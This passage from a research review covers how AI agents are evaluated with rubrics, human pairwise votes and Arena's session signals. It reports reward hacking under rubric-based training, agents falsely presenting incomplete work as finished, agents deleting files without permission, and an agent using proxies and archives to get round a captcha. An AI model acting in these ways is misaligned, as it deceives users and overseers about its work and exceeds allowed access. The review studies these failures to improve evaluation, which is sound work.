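Criteria from pairs raised the win rate of the human-written rubric by up to 8.6 percentage points, while criteria from single answers raised it by 1.7. This is one of the few direct tests of whether comparison yields better criteria, and it favours comparison. The test isn't entirely fair, however, because the single answers came from the original model, so only the pairs showed what the model in training was doing wrong. That may explain some of the advantage.

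The results in the right-hand column are weaker. The human-written rubric raised the win rate by 16 points, but this gain disappeared after the adjustment for length. The model had apparently learned to write longer answers, which the automatic judge rated more highly. Adding criteria from pairs produced a real but much smaller improvement of two to three points over the original model.

In other cases, training on a rubric has made answers worse. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same small model on medical and science questions and had three stronger language models check the results. One cause was the judge model used in training. When it was weak, the stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% by the end. Typical mistakes were crediting an answer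 that met only half of a two-part criterion or merely touched on the right topic. With a better judge model, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

But the rubric was incomplete, so a better judge model did not solve the problem. On the medical questions, the stronger judge models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 higher than the original's on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 2.91 lower on conciseness.

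Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics gave too much credit for what an answer included. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that an answer could meet by containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was on avoiding errors and other faults. It is easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways it can go wrong. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and the final judges were language models, not doctors. However, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar result for clinical consultations. Training raised coverage of required content by five points but lowered appropriateness by 28 points, to less than half its starting level. The loss showed up only on criteria that the training had left out.

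Comparisons between agents might produce more balanced rubrics, since raters complain as well as praise. A kitchen rubric that only rewards good actions doesn't discourage bad ones. An agent can look inside the microwave, shut every door and also make a pointless trip to the bin without losing points. If raters have complained about the bin, the developer can add a penalty for pointless trips, like the navigation agent's penalty for collisions.

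Developers can also leave out a random selection of criteria at each step, as in *Rubric Dropout*, so that the rubric keeps changing during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to find and repair weak criteria before training begins. Neither method can add a penalty for a fault that nobody has thought of, so developers still need raters to compare the trained agent with the original without seeing the rubric.

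### Moving a criterion to a new task

A criterion that worked on one task may not make sense on another. Zhu and colleagues' criteria for Baba Is AI included "win condition recognition", which carried over from 6 puzzles to the other 34 but has no meaning in a kitchen task. Before relying on a criterion for a new task, developers should apply it to a varied sample of trajectories from that task and let the judge model answer "not applicable". If the judge gives that answer most of the time, or if two people disagree about what the definition covers, the wording needs revising.

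The judge model also has to notice when an agent fails the criterion. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested 14 language models as checkers of feedback on faulty computer programs. Most accepted more than 96% of the correct feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. Suppose a judge model with those rates assesses whether agents shut the fridge. An agent that does so in 90% of its attempts will score about 94%, and one that does so in 60% will score about 88%, so the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 6. Someone who knows the judge model's two error rates can correct for this by scaling the gap back up, but that also makes random errors nearly five times as large.

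Newer judge models may do better, but developers can measure the rates on their own task by planting faults. For example, they can copy trajectories in which the agent shuts the fridge, edit the copies so that the door stays open, and count how many the judge model catches. This is more informative than deleting sentences at random, as AgentEval's verifier did, because the planted fault is the one the criterion is meant to detect.

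Finally, developers need to find out whether people still care about the quality on the new task, and whether they prefer more or less of it, since even raters on a single task disagreed about smooth movement. Speed may matter a lot when an agent books a taxi but hardly at all when it runs a weekly backup. A rough check needs only a few new votes. If the agent that does better on a criterion has a true win rate of 65%, about 85 comparisons between successful agents that differ on that criterion give an 80% chance of distinguishing that rate from 50%.

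## Does the method work for agents doing long everyday tasks?

In most of the studies so far, raters watched something short, such as a character running across a map or a robot arm closing a drawer. An agent that plans a holiday or tidies a spreadsheet may work for much longer, and some of what it does never appears on screen. Two research groups have asked people to make up their own tasks and compare agents on them, one on computer desktops and the other on the web.

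### Votes on people's own desktop tasks

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where a user gives two anonymous agents the same task. The user picks Windows or Ubuntu, prepares the desktop by uploading files or opening websites, and types an instruction, such as posting a CV in a Slack channel about jobs. The agents then work in parallel on identical virtual computers. The user can watch both desktops live and afterwards sees the two runs side by side as a series of short animations. Each animation shows the screen before and after one action, with boxes marking clicks and icons marking typing.

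On the form, users choose which agent did better, or rate both as equally good or equally bad. They also mark each agent's work as correct, partially correct or wrong, and can label its safety and efficiency. They can give individual steps a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and explain their vote in a text box.

Wang and colleagues kept 2,201 votes on 12 agents from 1,058 people, about three-quarters of them paid. They dropped duplicate tasks, tasks that did not need a desktop, and agents that got fewer than 10% of their first 100 tasks right. When three people each labelled 100 of the runs again, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.72 for preference and 0.78 for correctness, well above the 0.44 or 0.56 in the 2021 building contest.

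The table shows the five agents that also have results on fixed benchmarks, ranked among themselves. OSWorld consists of desktop tasks, and the other two benchmarks of web tasks.

| Agent | Score from votes | Marked correct | Rank by votes | OSWorld | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1167 | 52.0% | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1140 | 52.3% | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
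| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1092 | 49.9% | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Operator | 1064 | 37.4% | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1023 | 35.8% | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

(The paper's own comparison chart puts Operator above UI-TARS-1.5 in the users' ranking. The table follows the scores.)

UI-TARS-1.5 and Operator beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet on both web benchmarks, but users preferred Claude 3.7 Sonnet to either. The user preference scores are Bradley–Terry strengths on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 48-point lead over UI-TARS-1.5 corresponds to winning about 57% of comparisons, so the reversal is not large. CoAct-1, an agent that writes code and calls software tools as well as clicking, fell further from its benchmark result. Its reported success rate on a revised version of OSWorld was 60.1%, but users marked only 41.8% of its work correct and it came fifth of the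 12.

The users' tasks differed from the benchmarks', so these reversals do not show that the users' criteria differed as well. Wang and colleagues split 1,000 of the users' tasks by whether they resembled OSWorld's, and the ranking differed between the two groups. UI-TARS-1.5, for example, did better on the tasks that resembled OSWorld's. To isolate the effect of the criteria, researchers would have to collect votes on the benchmark's own tasks.

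### What explained the votes

Correctness predicted the votes best. When users had marked both agents correct, neither the agent with fewer steps nor the one that responded faster won consistently. This is the most direct evidence so far on "the first agent was faster", and it suggests that speed matters little to people who have just watched two agents do a desktop task. (The replay leaves out the waiting between actions, however, so a user who relied on it could hardly have noticed which agent was slow.)

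Correctness may be so strongly linked to the votes for two less interesting reasons. The same person marked the agents correct or wrong and cast the vote, so a halo effect could have linked the answers. The agents also failed often. If two agents each succeed 52% of the time, independently, both succeed in only about 27% of comparisons. In the rest, at least one agent has failed, so raters have an obvious reason to choose the other or call a tie.

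Agents could also stop to ask the user for clarification, and those that did so once or twice won more often than those that asked nothing or asked many questions. Wang and colleagues conclude that users value a well-timed question. This is plausible because instructions average only 17 words and often leave out something important, such as where a file is. But Claude Sonnet 4 and Operator, which the researchers single out for asking good questions, may have won for other reasons. Comparing sessions in which the same agent did and did not ask would control for differences between agents.

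Wang and colleagues also studied 100 selected cases and found that users sometimes preferred an agent that failed if it had understood the request, made some progress or tried to correct its own mistakes. The cases don't show how often this happens.

A rubric for desktop agents could sensibly include "asks when the instruction is unclear" and "notices and repairs its own mistakes". Neither is among the seven criteria that AgentEval's critic proposed for the simulated household. But Wang and colleagues inferred them by relating votes to logged behaviour and reading cases, much as the researchers in section five tried to recover criteria from votes. Coding the comments in the optional text box would show whether users name the same qualities themselves.

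### A second opinion on browser agents

In *BrowserArena*, Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) collected 109 comparisons from 98 paid users. Each user wrote a task that required visiting websites, such as comparing bus fares across ticket sellers. Two language models, chosen at random from five, then attempted it with the same browser software. The user saw both final answers, a written log of each agent's steps and an animation of its browser. They marked each step as correct or incorrect, explained what was wrong with the incorrect ones, and voted for one agent or a tie.

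DeepSeek-R1 came first, although it was the only one of the five models that could not process images. The ranking is very uncertain because the 109 comparisons were spread over ten possible pairs, which gives only about 11 comparisons per pair.

Anupam and colleagues then showed 25 of the comparisons to new raters, who gave 165 votes. The majority of the new raters agreed with the original user on 63.2% of comparisons, and individual new raters agreed with each other on 57.6%. (63.2% is not a possible share of 25 comparisons, but 12 out of 19 would fit.) If raters used each of the three options equally often, they would agree by chance about a third of the time, so 57.6% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.36. Most of the disagreement was over ties. With ties removed, the majority always agreed with the original user, and individual raters agreed with each other 83% of the time. So people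 mostly agreed on which agent was better, but not on how much better it had to be for them to choose it over a tie.

The new raters took 57 seconds on average to choose. That is long enough to compare two final answers and skim the animations, but hardly long enough to follow two browsing sessions step by step. Their agreement with the original users may therefore reflect the final answers more than how the agents reached them.

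Two models judged the same material. GPT-4o matched the original user's vote on 68% of the comparisons and o4-mini on 58%. GPT-4o did slightly better than the majority of new raters did with ties included, so the figures don't really support Anupam and colleagues' description of a sizable gap between models and people. On 25 comparisons, the 95% interval for 68% runs from about 48% to 83%, which is too wide to show whether GPT-4o or the majority of new raters is the better substitute for the original user. GPT-4o's agreement rose to 79% with only the written logs and fell to 48% with only the animations. Both models are old, and newer ones may handle video better.

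### When success no longer decides

Raters agreed much less in a study that told them to ignore whether the agent succeeded. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026), language models played customers with different personalities who booked hotels and restaurants through an assistant. One version of the assistant had no information about the customer's personality, one tried to adapt to it from the conversation, and one received a description of it. Two annotators read each of 175 pairs of dialogues and chose the assistant that the customer would find more satisfying, based on qualities such as tone, clarity and helpfulness.

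The two annotators made the same choice for only 47.4% of pairs. The kappa was 0.189, which implies that they would have agreed on about 35% by chance. Annotators called a tie in 22% of ratings. Even without ties, they agreed on only 65.1% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.304.

One possible cause of the contrast with the desktop study's alpha of 0.72 is that the annotators had to guess what a simulated customer would like, whereas the desktop users described their own preferences. The contrast also fits the pattern in the earlier studies, where raters looked first at whether the agent did the job. If failures account for much of the agreement, agreement will fall as agents improve, and researchers will need more votes to learn about style.

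Judge models agreed with the annotators more often than the annotators agreed with each other, on 59.0% of ratings with ties and 76.3% without. A more consistent rater would produce the same result without understanding people any better than the annotators do. Suppose one dialogue in each pair really is better and each annotator independently identifies it with the same probability. The annotators' agreement rate of 65.1% then means that each is right about 77.5% of the time (0.775² + 0.225² ≈ 0.651). A judge that was always right would agree with them 77.5% of the time, close to the models' 76.3%. This calculation assumes that the models don't share the annotators' mistakes. If both favour longer or friendlier replies, the models could score just as well without being right.

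### Runs that are too long or too different to compare

The most obvious obstacle is the length of the tasks. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) reports that an agent took more than 40 minutes and 50 steps to create a user account with restricted access. Watching two such runs side by side in real time would take a rater more than seven times as long as the average Minecraft comparison in *BEDD*. At that length, the 3,049 comparisons in *BEDD* would have taken about 2,000 hours instead of 273.

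Replays shorten the wait for raters, but they may still have too much to read. Arena (2026), the company that grew out of the Chatbot Arena site, reports on people who use agents on its website for programming, research and other work. In about 32% of recent sessions, the model had at least 128,000 tokens of input by the final turn, and in 8% it had at least a million. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading 128,000 tokens takes more than six hours. Much of this is presumably files and program output that nobody would read in full, but a rater who skips it may miss the line that shows what went wrong.

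Two runs of the same task can also diverge early. In a follow-up experiment, Anupam and colleagues gave agents 220 tasks involving the travel site Expedia, which blocked them with a captcha (a puzzle meant to keep programs out). Claude 3.7 Sonnet was much more likely than the other models to try a different website. The model o4-mini tried a wider range of workarounds, including other countries' versions of the site, public proxies and the Internet Archive. A rater might then have to compare hotel prices from two different sources, one of them possibly out of date. The rater would also have to decide whether getting round a captcha is resourceful or improper, which a vote on "which did better" doesn't settle.

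Runs diverge even faster when the agent converses with a user. According to Arena, people usually begin by handing over a whole job, but after seeing the first response they take back control far more often than they give the agent more freedom. Two agents that make different first attempts will therefore receive different corrections. Suppose two household agents each plan a family's meals for a week. One buys apples on Monday, and the other uses up the pears. By Thursday they have different ingredients and have received different complaints, so a rater who prefers the first agent's Thursday dinner may be judging a decision it made on Monday.

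### What a rater cannot see

Comparing two agents should help raters notice omissions. A rater who sees one agent check the milk's use-by date will notice that the other didn't. But this works only if the rater can see the check. CoAct-1's errors often arose in its tool calls, which the replay did not show. Users could see that the agent did badly and vote against it, but any reason they gave based on the replay would have missed the cause.

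An agent's report can hide a failure. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that could run commands on a computer. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. A rater who compared such a report with another agent's honest account of a partial failure might well prefer the false report.

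DeepSeek-R1 in *BrowserArena* is a possible example. In 80 follow-up tasks on the BBC's website, it never detected a privacy banner that covered part of the page, yet it marked tasks as complete more often than any other model. Users had also ranked it first. Anupam and colleagues call its reports misleading, but the model read the page's elements as text, so it may sometimes have found the headlines despite the banner. The only way to settle this is to check its answers against the website, which a rater who spends 57 seconds on a comparison is unlikely to do.

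### Speed that belongs to the server

A rater can see which agent finishes first but usually can't see why. Abhyankar and colleagues broke down the time Agent S2 spent on 37 desktop tasks. Calls to a large language model to plan each step and reflect on the last one took 75% to 94% of the time. Clicking, typing and taking screenshots took very little. In one example, an agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which would take most people less than 30 seconds.

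How long these calls take depends on the model's size, the hardware, how busy the provider is and what the agent asks. If the provider answered twice as quickly, a task would take 38% to 47% less time even if the agent behaved the same way. A rater who writes "it was quicker" may therefore be describing the provider's speed. If a developer turned that reason into a reward for taking fewer steps, they would be training the agent on something the rater had not noticed.

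Run time also grows faster than the number of steps. The agent sends its whole history to the model at every step, so late steps can take three times as long as early ones. If the time per step rises evenly from one unit to three over 50 steps, the first 25 steps take 37.5 units and the whole run takes 100. An agent that needs 50 steps instead of 25 would therefore take about 2.7 times as long. Abhyankar and colleagues wrote out an efficient human solution for each of OSWorld's 369 tasks and found that even the leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary.

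Researchers can separate the two kinds of speed by replaying both runs with the same delay after each action. Raters would then see differences in the number of steps but not in the server's response time. A second group of raters could watch the runs in real time, as users do.

### Users who want different things

Even when runs are short and fully visible, one ranking may not suit everyone. In the dialogue study, judge models preferred an assistant given a description of the customer's personality to one without it, by 57% to 39%. For customers open to new experiences, the margin was 82% to 17%. For disagreeable customers, the preference reversed, to 32% against 68%, mainly because two of the three assistant models were hostile in return.

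The customers were simulated and the judges were models, so these figures don't measure how much real people differ. The desktop study has some evidence from real users. CoAct-1 was competitive on technical tasks, especially among people who knew a lot about technology. These people may have found its direct use of code easier to follow, or chosen tasks that suited it.

If users differ like this, a single Bradley–Terry score describes the mix of people who happened to vote. A developer can fit separate weights for different groups by collecting several votes from each person, along with some information about them. On a site where each visitor brings one long task and votes once, differences between users are hard to tell from differences between tasks.

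### Why Arena uses single sessions

Arena based its earlier leaderboards on pairwise votes, but did not use them for the agent leaderboard it launched in June 2026. In explaining the change, it mostly argued for the new method, saying that agents' tasks are becoming more varied and complex, that a session with one agent already contains a stream of feedback, and that developers want to know which part of an agent is responsible for a result. The problems of length and divergence are probably reasons too. People who come to get their own work done are unlikely to want to supervise two agents at once.

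Arena instead assigns each session a configuration at random. The configuration can include the main model, the tools and the system prompt, although only the main model varied in the first leaderboard. For each signal, such as whether the user confirmed that the task succeeded, Arena estimates

effect of a model = average outcome with that model − average outcome with a randomly chosen model.

If users confirm success in 70% of one model's tasks and in 60% of tasks across all models, that model's effect is +10 percentage points. Random assignment spreads difficult tasks and demanding users evenly across the models, apart from chance differences. By 13 August 2026, Arena had 1,793,983 sessions with 49 models, and Claude Opus 5 at its "High" setting had an overall effect of +12.19%.

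The first leaderboard combined five signals:

- Confirmed success: the user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for a task.
- Praise or complaint: whether the user's messages contain more explicit praise or more explicit complaints.
- Steerability: whether the user accepts the agent's attempt to fix something after a correction.
- Bash recovery: how soon the agent issues a working command after one that failed through its own fault. (Bash is a program for typing commands to a computer.)
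- Tool hallucination: whether the agent tries to use a tool that does not exist.

Arena computed a ranking for each signal and then averaged them.

Arena soon had to change two of the definitions, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Steerability counted only what happened after a correction, so a model that needed no corrections got no credit. An agent that made 20 mistakes and fixed 18 would score 90%, while one that made a single mistake and failed to fix it would score 0%, although most people would rather work with the second. On 30 September, Arena began to assess every turn that it could judge. On 12 October, it changed the bash signal so that a judge model decided which commands had really failed, because the earlier rules had counted some correct tests and empty searches as errors.

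### Incomplete work presented as complete

When a user asks for several things at once, agents in Arena's sessions usually cover every part. When they fall short, they most often leave one part incomplete. More rarely, an agent presents the work as finished when it could have pointed out the gap, which Arena calls "bluffing".

Bluffing could distort confirmed success as easily as it distorts votes. Suppose two agents each complete 60 tasks out of 100, and users approve all of the completed tasks. The honest agent admits its 40 failures, and users disapprove of all of them. The other claims to have completed 20 of the tasks it failed, and users believe half of those claims. It gets 70 approvals to the honest agent's 60, although both completed the same number of tasks.

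On 8 October, Arena added an Alignment Index for failures of this kind. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), it measures unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. The first edition compared 27 models over 90,000 sessions. Arena reports that newer generations of models score better, but that even the leading ones sometimes delete files without permission or claim to have run checks that they never ran.

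On 18 November, Arena updated the signals and their definitions again and introduced an overall Agent Arena Index. The site now has separate rankings for alignment, work, coding, chat, task outcome, steering and tool use. Scores that used to be percentages are now points on an index. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), dated 22 November, is based on 1,064,228 sessions with 69 models. Claude Fable 5.2 leads it with 1,487 points, 107 more than the second-place model.

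### What the signals gain and lose

Single sessions avoid several of the problems with pairwise votes. The person judging the agent is the one who needs the work, and has often worked with it for the whole session. Nobody has to compare two runs that have diverged. The signals are also unaffected by screen position. In May 2026, Arena found that votes in one type of chat comparison favoured the model on the left, and it added a term to the Bradley–Terry model to correct for this.

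Comparing success rates between separate groups of sessions requires far more data than pairwise voting. About 85 pairwise votes are usually enough to detect that one agent wins 65% of the time (see section seven). Researchers need nearly 1,500 sessions with each agent to distinguish a success rate of 65% from one of 60% with the same reliability. Arena gets more than 100,000 sessions a week, far more than a university group that pays its raters does.

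Random assignment also doesn't ensure that users respond. If many people close the window without clicking either button, confirmed success describes only the people who clicked. A more annoying agent could then look better than a less annoying one because its users leave instead of clicking "disapprove".

A larger drawback for eliciting criteria is that Arena's staff chose the signals, though users supply the outcomes of some of them. The first leaderboard averaged its five signals, so calling a nonexistent tool counted as much as failing a task, but nobody asked users whether it should. A model that gained 10 points on confirmed success and lost 10 on tool hallucination would have had an average overall score. Most users would presumably prefer it to the average model, since they see the result but never see the tool call.

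The redefinitions also show the same limitation. Arena found by inspection that its steerability signal left out models that got things right the first time. The pairwise question "which agent did better?" would have avoided this flaw, because a voter can give credit for anything, including the absence of mistakes.

The sessions do contain stated reasons, however. A user who writes "you misread the file" has named a fault during the task, without prompting from a researcher. Arena's praise signal records only whether such remarks are positive or negative. Sorting the remarks by subject would produce a list of criteria from real work, and Zhu and colleagues did something similar with comments on single trajectories.

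Arena still collects some pairwise votes for agents. Since 21 October, users whose request calls for an image can choose between two versions of it. Two images fit on one screen, and a person can view both in seconds.

### Making long runs easier to judge

Researchers who still want comparisons can shorten what raters look at. The simplest way is to summarise each trajectory, but the summary must not rely on the agent's own account, which may contain the false claim that a rater needs to catch. A program could instead list changes on the computer, such as files created or deleted, messages sent and money spent. For the kitchen agents, the list would cover what is in the fridge and which doors are open. Such a list shows side effects that a replay leaves out, but not whether the agent did the work in a sensible order.

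Comparing individual steps preserves their order. Anupam and colleagues found the problems with captchas and privacy banners by grouping users' explanations of incorrect steps with the help of language models. The process was slow for users, who typically took about 35 minutes to write a task, annotate both runs and vote. They also judged each step against the agent's goal for that step, so a well-executed step towards a foolish goal counted as correct.

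Step-level comparison solves the problem of divergence only if the two agents start each step from the same state. Researchers could arrange this on virtual computers by saving the state of one run at an interesting moment, such as just after an error, and letting both agents continue from there for a few minutes. Raters would get short, comparable clips from the middle of a long task. But the clips wouldn't show how an agent's early decisions affect its later ones, so raters would still need to compare some whole runs.

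Judge models can help raters read long transcripts. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a judge model that reads transcripts of coding sessions and applies a rubric for each type of misbehaviour. The judge model reports whether the behaviour occurred, whether the decision was a close call and whether the behaviour was severe, for instance because the agent did something destructive and hard to undo. A rater comparing two runs could go straight to the flagged passages in each. The judge model finds only what its rubrics describe, so raters should also see a few passages picked at random.

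In the dialogue study, the two judge models agreed with each other on 74% of pairs. On those pairs, their choice matched the annotators' 83.2% of the time when nobody called a tie. Researchers could therefore let the models decide the pairs they agree on and send each of the rest to several people. People should still vote on a sample of the pairs the models agree on, because two models can share a bias. Arena reports that judge models choose their own responses 70% more often than people do, so a model should not judge a comparison that includes its own response.

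People in such a scheme should vote and write down their reasons before they see the judge model's verdict. If they use the flagged passages, researchers also need to record which passages each person opened. Otherwise a criterion may appear in many stated reasons only because the model kept pointing to it.
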